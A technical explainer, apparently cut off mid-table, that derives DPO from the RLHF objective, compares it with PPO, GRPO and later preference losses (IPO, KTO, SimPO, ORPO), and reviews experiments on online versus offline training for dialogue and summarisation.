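# Comparing RL-Free Preference Methods with RLHF on Dialogue, Summarisation and Machine Translation

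## How RLHF and RL-free methods learn from preferences

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. The model can already write by this stage, because it has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and has usually learned from a smaller set of example answers too. Developers use preference learning for chat assistants, summarisers and translation systems, partly because people can often tell which of two answers they prefer when they could not easily write a good one.

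Two families of methods train language models on preference judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the judgements to build a scoring model, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. RL-free methods drop the scoring model and adjust the language model directly on the judged answers. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived from the RLHF objective in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Because the two methods share an objective, it makes sense to ask whether DPO, which needs less compute, works as well as RLHF.

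### From example answers to preference pairs

Both families normally start from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers. The model learns the format and the domain, but SFT has no term that lowers the probability of bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers from a public dialogue dataset. The probability of the rejected answers, which the model never trained on, rose at nearly the same rate as that of the preferred answers, because the model was learning to write dialogue in general, both good and bad.

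Preference pairs supply the missing contrast. A pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To learn from pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

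The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, a property the DPO derivation depends on.

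The Bradley-Terry model also puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, which rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raters do produce such cycles, so the model only approximates their preferences. RLHF and DPO both rely on this approximation.

### RLHF: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

RLHF estimates the hidden reward explicitly. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model $r_\phi$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

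$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher.

The next stage trains the language model itself, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi_\theta$. The objective is

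$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the current model's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current model's answers, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on, and a high score on a very different answer may mean little. The penalty also helps to keep the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

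Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this directly, since the answers come from sampling discrete tokens, and one cannot differentiate through the sampling. Hence the reinforcement learning. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe the usual framing: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action is the choice of the next token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, then repeats a loop:

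1. Sample answers from the current model for a batch of prompts.
2. Score each answer with the reward model and subtract the drift penalty, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
3. Estimate the advantage of each token, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a second network, the value network, which learns alongside the policy.
4. Raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the rest. PPO clips the update, so that a token gains nothing further once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction from where it stood when the model wrote the sample.

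Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) changes the third step. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it needs no value network. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so the first answer gets a negative advantage, the middle two get zero and the last gets a positive one. Implementations usually also divide these advantages by the spread of the scores. Some GRPO runs omit part of the objective above. For example, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used groups of four and set the KL penalty to zero.

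PPO is computationally demanding because it uses up to four networks (policy, reference model, reward model and value network) and has to generate new text throughout training. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) describes the procedure as slow, mostly because of the sampling, and quite unstable in practice. These problems gave researchers good reason to look for alternatives.

### Deriving DPO

The way around starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt $x$ and let $r$ be any reward function. With the KL term written out, the quantity to maximise is

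$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) \right]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

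where the normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$ at all. The first is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In words, the ideal model takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales. A small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the result near the reference.

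As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho^*(y)$ is the log-ratio of the answer, positive where the optimal model finds it likelier than the reference model does. The awkward term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the formula, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels:

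$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho^*(y_w) - \rho^*(y_l)] \big)$$

The probability of a preference now depends on the optimal policy and the reference model, with no separate reward anywhere. What remains is to put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)] \big) \Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

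The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $r_\phi$ replaced by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the model's implicit reward. Training uses two networks and a fixed set of preference pairs. It generates no text, so DPO is an offline method, unlike PPO, which is online.

The gradient of the loss makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each pair is weighted more heavily the more the implicit reward favours the rejected answer, and this weighting matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a loss that raises one probability and lowers the other without the weighting, and on summarisation it produced a model that wrote the word "when" over and over.

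### One pair in numbers

This example uses two 40-token answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper. The first two rows show invented log-probabilities of whole answers, so a value nearer zero means a more likely answer.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Model after some training | −58 | −55 |
| Log-ratio (trained minus reference) | +2 | −5 |

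Before training, the model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After training, the gap between the log-ratios is $2 - (-5) = 7$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.7, so the implied probability of the recorded preference is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$ and the loss falls to 0.403. With $\beta = 0.5$, which the DPO paper used for summarising Reddit posts, the same gap would give a loss of only 0.030. Further training on the pair would then change the model very little, so $\beta$ limits drift from the reference without an explicit penalty.

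In this example, the trained model still gives the rejected answer about 20 times the probability of the chosen one (their log-probabilities are −55 and −58). Compared with the reference model, DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, but it need not make the chosen answer the more likely of the two. The loss can also be the same when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. If training had ended at −63 for the chosen answer and −60 for the rejected one, the log-ratios would be −3 and −10, so the gap would still be 7 and the loss still 0.403. The probability lost by both answers would go to answers that nobody judged.

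### What the later losses change

Many related methods soon followed DPO. Four of them appear often in comparisons, and each responds to a particular criticism of the DPO loss.

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) addresses overfitting. Most datasets hold one judgement per pair, so as far as the data go the chosen answer wins every time, and Bradley-Terry can represent certainty only with an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that the DPO loss therefore goes on rewarding a wider gap for ever, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO sets a target for the gap and penalises any distance from it:

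$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( \rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. The pair in the table has reached 7, so IPO would pull it back towards 5, while DPO would keep pushing it higher. The drawback, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, is that IPO uses the same target for every pair, whether the choice was obvious or a near tie. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated DPO's problem only on toy examples with three or four possible answers, where DPO ended up ignoring the reference model at every regularisation strength they tried. They also suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem, because in practice the reward model never fits the data perfectly and its rewards stay finite. If they are right, DPO loses this benefit by not training a separate reward model.

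**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) does without pairs. It needs only single answers with a label of good or bad, which are cheaper to collect, and its shape comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Writing $\rho$ for the log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ of a single answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

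Here $z_0$ is a rough estimate of the model's overall KL divergence from the reference, which Ethayarajh and colleagues obtain by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Because the sigmoid flattens at both ends, answers with extreme log-ratios have little influence. This protects against mislabelled data, but it may also stop the model from learning some hard but correct examples.

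**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had found that after DPO training the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs, which is the first oddity in the example above turning up on real data. Their loss compares those averages directly and demands a lead of at least $\gamma$:

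$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

where $\lvert y \rvert$ is the number of tokens. For the pair in the table the averages are −1.45 and −1.375, so by this measure the order is still wrong. Dividing by length matters as well, since without it Meng and colleagues saw their models drift towards longer and worse answers. SimPO has no KL term, and they rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting point.

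**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges SFT and preference learning into one stage, also without a reference model. It keeps the usual SFT loss on the chosen answer and adds a penalty based on odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1 - P_\theta}$$

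with $P_\theta$ the exponential of the average token log-probability. Hong and colleagues used small weights, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 on their larger models, since on their account a mild push against the rejected style is enough. ORPO has no separate SFT model to start from, which makes it awkward to place in a comparison where every other method gets the same one.

Methods that train directly on rankings predate DPO's relatives. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin, and adds an SFT-style term. Much like SimPO, RRHF ranks answers by average log-probability, but it uses a hinge loss with no margin. CPO, a relative of DPO without the reference model, matters mainly in machine translation.

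### The claim and its weak points

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO is "at least as effective" as PPO-based RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with far less tuning. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters. On dialogue, they had no PPO model that beat the untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a proxy for PPO.

RLHF and DPO share an objective, but this does not guarantee that they produce the same policy in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the optimal policies coincide whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum. This result applies to ideal optimisers, and a real run with finite data and a limited number of steps may stop somewhere else. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, dispute even the theoretical result and argue that DPO converges to a different distribution from the $\pi^*$ of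 the original derivation. The derivation is also specific to DPO. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model in their losses, so it does not guarantee that they will match RLHF.

The papers that introduced the later methods offer limited evidence on how they compare with RLHF. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other offline methods and left PPO to future work. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a method they call PPO, but it learned from a fixed dataset with rewards of +1 and −1, without a reward model or fresh samples, so their results provide little evidence about RLHF in practice. As Li complains, each paper also tends to use its own base models, data and benchmarks.

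In Li's own study, the ranking of methods changed with model size. He put the methods into one codebase and trained them on grade-school maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, solved 58.0% of the test problems and DPO solved 49.1%. None of 19 alternatives to the plain DPO loss beat it significantly at that size, and SimPO was significantly worse. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%, although Li ran no online method at that size. Maths problems also have one right answer that a program can check, which summaries, translations and chat replies mostly lack, and the gaps between methods nearly disappeared on benchmarks outside the training task. Neither the GRPO result nor the SimPO result can therefore be assumed to hold for dialogue, summarisation or translation.

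## Deciding which difference to test

Suppose a team trains one model with DPO and another with PPO, and raters prefer the PPO model. The team still does not know why, because the two runs usually differ in three ways: where the answers came from (a fixed dataset or the current model), what supplied the training signal (raters' choices or a reward model), and the loss.

The loss, the source of the answers and the training signal can be changed separately. For example, both answers in a DPO pair can come from the model being trained, and a reward model can decide which one is preferred. Online DPO does this throughout training by sampling new answers, scoring them and applying the DPO loss to the best and the worst. It uses the same source of answers and the same signal as PPO, so only the loss differs.

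### A grid of training arms

All the arms below should start from the same SFT model. The reward model should learn from the same human preference pairs that offline DPO uses, since otherwise RLHF benefits from extra data.

| Arm | Source of answers | Signal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | Fixed dataset | Human choices, with rejected answers dropped | SFT |
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | Human choices | DPO |
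| Self-sampled DPO | Starting model, once, before training | Reward model | DPO |
| Online DPO | Current model, throughout training | Reward model | DPO |
| PPO or GRPO | Current model, throughout training | Reward model | Policy gradient |
| Best-of-N | Starting model, at the time of use | Reward model | None |

Comparing SFT on chosen answers with offline DPO shows whether the model learns anything from the rejected answers. If the two methods perform equally well, the preference data is useful only as a set of good examples.

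Moving from offline DPO to self-sampled DPO changes both the answers and the labels. Separating their effects requires another arm, in which the reward model relabels the answers in the fixed dataset. Comparing self-sampled with online DPO tests whether answers sampled from the starting model become less useful as training changes the model. Comparing online DPO with PPO or GRPO isolates the loss, and is the closest thing to a test of reinforcement learning itself.

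Best-of-N requires no training. The starting model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, which shows how much the reward model can improve the output by selection alone. If PPO does worse than best-of-N with the same reward model, the problem is more likely to be in the PPO run than in the reward model.

Offline DPO against PPO is still a sensible comparison for somebody choosing between two complete pipelines. It just cannot explain its own result.

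The names of the arms need care because papers use different names for similar methods. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, sampled 25 answers per prompt from a starting model, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the top and bottom ones. They called this online DPO, although they sampled only once per round of training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also trained on answers from the starting model, scored by a reward model, but called this offline DPO. The table above lists both as self-sampled DPO.

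### Whether online DPO is RL-free

Online DPO has no policy gradient, value network or advantage estimates, so it is RL-free if judged by its loss. But it learns from a reward model's judgments of answers it has just generated, which is much of what people mean by reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues list it among reinforcement learning methods. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reserve the name RLHF for the two-stage procedure and treat online DPO as a variant of DPO. Su and colleagues classify methods by how much information about the reward their losses require. PPO requires the reward's value, while DPO, even when run online, requires only the outcome of a comparison.

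Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) is a borderline case. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, sample several answers from the current model $\pi_t$, score them, and compute each one's advantage $A$ over the group average, much as GRPO does. They then run ordinary SFT on those answers, giving each the weight

$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\!\left(\frac{A}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

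The exponential gives more weight to answers that scored well, and the ratio gives less weight to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalties for drift from the reference model and from the current model. No answer gets a negative weight, so the model still copies poor answers, but less strongly. He et al. call the method RL-free because of its loss, though it uses online samples, a reward signal, advantages and a KL penalty.

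The results show how much depends on the label. GPT-4-Turbo judged each model's outputs against reference answers on Reddit summaries and two dialogue datasets. RLOO, which appears in the table, is a simpler method related to PPO that doesn't use a value network.

| Win rate (%) | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Online DPO | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
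| PPO | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| RLOO | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

RL-free training wins on all three datasets if DAR counts as RL-free, but reinforcement learning wins on all three, by 31 points on summaries, if DAR and online DPO count as reinforcement learning. Comparing only offline DPO with PPO would have shown a near tie on summaries, a clear DPO win on helpfulness and a PPO win on harmlessness.

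The methods in the table also differ in more than whether they use RL. Online DPO learned from a language model's pairwise choices, while PPO, RLOO and DAR learned from its scores. On helpfulness, the online DPO answers averaged 654 characters and the PPO answers 185. A comparison should therefore name the specific setups it tested in its headline and leave "RL-free" for the discussion.

### The three-action counterexample

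In theory, RLHF and DPO can reach the same policy if both are perfectly optimised. Swamy and colleagues proved that this holds however few preference pairs there are, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and that set contains the best solution. Sampling new answers from the model adds no human judgements, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the existing pairs. If the two methods perform differently, at least one of these assumptions must therefore have failed.

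Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO has solutions that PPO cannot reach. By their theorem, every policy that comes from fitting a reward model and then solving the RLHF objective also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot result from RLHF. They support the second claim with an example that has three possible answers and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

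| Probability of | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained model's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. It does not depend on where the remaining probability goes, so a model that gives 90% of it to $y_3$, which nobody judged, is still optimal. RLHF cannot produce that model because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

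The example depends entirely on the reference model giving $y_3$ zero probability. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the DPO solution in the table still has zero loss, but RLHF can reach it too. The single preference pair doesn't include $y_3$, so the reward model may give it any score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score 0.61 above that of $y_1$ is enough, because $0.01 \times e^{6.1}$ is about nine times 0.495.

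Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never outputs an exact zero, so the strict form of the theorem does not apply to them. The missing comparisons also matter. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when the reference model and the sampling distribution both give every answer some probability. No real dataset comes close to covering every possible answer, but reward models have the same problem.

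A weaker point still holds. If PPO starts to favour $y_3$, it will sample $y_3$, the reward model will score it, and the KL penalty will penalise the drift. Offline DPO never evaluates $y_3$. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers, all of which the reference model could produce. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. PPO also outperformed DPO in their dialogue experiments, even when they retrained DPO in rounds on its own answers.

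### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

Shi and colleagues dropped a different assumption by asking what happens when the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A model class is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can represent the right answer, for instance because the network is too small. They rated each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

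| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

RLHF optimises the wrong target when the reward model is weak, and DPO avoids this problem by fitting the preferences directly. When the policy is weak instead, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best explains the preference data, which can be worse. Online DPO cannot always close this gap, even with sampling designed to bring its loss closer to the RLHF objective. When the reward and policy classes are both weak but can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform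 both.

It is hard to say which cell describes a real project. When the two models are the same size, the policy's task is harder, because the reward model only scores a finished answer, whereas an ideal policy must account, at every token, for the reward of all the ways the answer might continue. But developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known case in which the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion.

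A second argument for RLHF is that it can learn more from limited data when the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward model's error can shrink like $k \log d / n$ with $n$ preference pairs, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$, because DPO's target mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities and the irrelevant features no longer drop out. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the numerators are about 69 for the reward model and 1,000 for DPO, ignoring constants.

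This is less decisive than it looks. The fast rate requires an estimator with a hard limit on the number of features it uses. Their computationally efficient estimator has a bound of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes (roughly $d^2$ and up) for which they proved DPO's limit. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. Their experiment is more relevant because it did use ordinary training. With between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

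They also tested the table's predictions on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and kept the true reward, but online DPO won when they used the full policy with a deliberately weak reward model. The models are tiny by current standards, and the experimenters chose which part to weaken, so the results confirm the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it matters.

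The quality of the reward model can decide which method wins a comparison. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs. A comparison should therefore report the reward model's size and its accuracy on held-out pairs. Rerunning PPO or GRPO with a stronger reward model would show whether DPO still wins.

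### Experiments on where the answers come from

The theory allows a gap in either direction, but the controlled experiments mostly favour fresh answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same IPO loss for online and offline training. They trained models of 770 million parameters on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the fixed data and judged the final models in place of human raters. The online runs could use only a smaller preference model trained on those labels.

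Tang and colleagues compared online and offline models that had drifted equally far from the SFT model, measured by KL divergence. At a given drift, the online models generally won more often, and their best checkpoints were better on all four datasets. The differences were largest on summarisation and helpfulness. The online models did better even though they used a single setting, while the offline models were tuned over learning rate, regularisation and training length. These comparisons all used training prompts, so they do not show how either method performs on new ones.

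They then tried to close the gap. They saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. Although the offline model trained on the same answers as the online one, it improved little, except on the general chat data. Pairs written entirely by a strong online model helped even less, barely lifting the offline model above its starting point. Offline training did improve when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. For offline training, the answers' similarity to the model's own output therefore seems to matter more than their quality. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

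Swamy and colleagues found that self-sampled DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points on Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4o. Both methods used the same loss, hyperparameters and number of training steps, and the gap stayed about the same when they cut the amount of preference data. But self-sampled DPO used both new answers and reward-model labels, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a follow-up, GPT-4o labelled answers from the SFT model, and self-sampled DPO from the same SFT model did no better than offline DPO trained on those answers. The two methods then used the same kind of answers and differed only in the source of the labels, which suggests that the labels were not the main source of the gain. A further round, on answers sampled from the trained DPO model, still helped.

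The two groups disagree about the cause. Tang and colleagues attribute it to sampling from the current model. Swamy and colleagues object that such samples add no new information, and propose instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On their account, the reward model learns a simple rule, so later training only has to search among policies that are best for some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

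If this account is right, the gap should vanish when writing is as easy as judging. With two-word summaries, it fell to about 1 point. It vanished when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, which nobody can judge without knowing that summary. These tests are good but not conclusive, because two words leave little room for any method to do better than another, and both tests replaced the human preference labels as well as the task.

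Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of the next step, from self-sampled to online DPO. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from real users. In both benchmarks, a model judge compares each answer to a chat prompt with a baseline's answer. AlpacaEval also adjusts for answer length.

| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
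|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Self-sampled DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers from a model updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat self-sampled DPO by 12 to 30 points, with the same loss and the same reward model. Updating the sampling model every 10 steps achieved most of the gain on three of the four measures. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, which the reward model favoured and the online models learned to write. The gap is still large, and it is in addition to any difference between self-sampled DPO and DPO on human pairs, which the experiments did not include.

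### Whether the loss matters

In the same table, the difference between online DPO and GRPO is smaller, and its direction depends on the measure. Online DPO leads by 4 to 8 points on three measures, and GRPO leads by 4 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. On a set of 500 maths problems, online DPO scored 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%, against 53.7% for self-sampled DPO.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, offer a reason why the two should be close: they argue that GRPO is a form of DPO. Take a group of $K$ answers to a maths problem, $m$ of them right (reward 1) and $n$ wrong (reward 0). After GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Write $\bar{s}^{+}$ and $\bar{s}^{-}$ for the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. Leaving out clipping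 and the KL penalty, the update is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(m\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{m}}\;\bar{s}^{+} - n\sqrt{\tfrac{m}{n}}\;\bar{s}^{-}\right) = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\left(\bar{s}^{+} - \bar{s}^{-}\right)$$

The DPO update for one pair has the same form: the chosen answer's gradient minus the rejected answer's, multiplied by a positive number. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states this as a theorem for right-or-wrong rewards and unclipped updates. On this view, a large group only supplies more pairs, so Wu and colleagues cut the group to two answers. They kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with an eighth of the samples.

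DPO and GRPO push in the same direction on any given pair, but they weight the pair differently and so can produce different final models. DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, measured against the reference model. GRPO's weight depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the group, and is zero if all are right or all are wrong. Wu and colleagues also worked with rewards that a program can check, whereas reward models for dialogue, summaries and translations give graded scores. In groups of more than two, GRPO uses the size of the differences between scores, which DPO does not use. In a group of two, GRPO does not use it either, because dividing by the spread gives equal and opposite advantages however far apart the scores are.

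On this evidence, comparing offline DPO with PPO probably measures mostly the effect of training on answers sampled during training. That comparison is still the right one for a team that wants to know whether it can do without sampling and a reward model, but finding out whether it can do without a reinforcement learning algorithm requires comparing online DPO with PPO or GRPO. Training one model with offline DPO, one with online DPO and one with either PPO or GRPO covers both questions. Best-of-N can be added without further training once the reward model exists.

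## Training both sides on equal terms

Even when a comparison of DPO with PPO includes the right arms, differences in training can confound the result. If the PPO model started from a better SFT checkpoint or had ten times as many tuning runs, its win reflects those advantages as well as the method. Even careful studies fail to match some of these conditions, and the effects can be larger than the usual gaps between methods.

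### The starting model and the preference pairs

The SFT checkpoint that all arms share should also serve as the reference model. DPO and PPO depend on SFT to different degrees. Xu and colleagues applied both methods to a 13-billion-parameter code model, with and without prior SFT on the task, and measured the share of programming problems solved within five attempts.

| Starting model | DPO | PPO |
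|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

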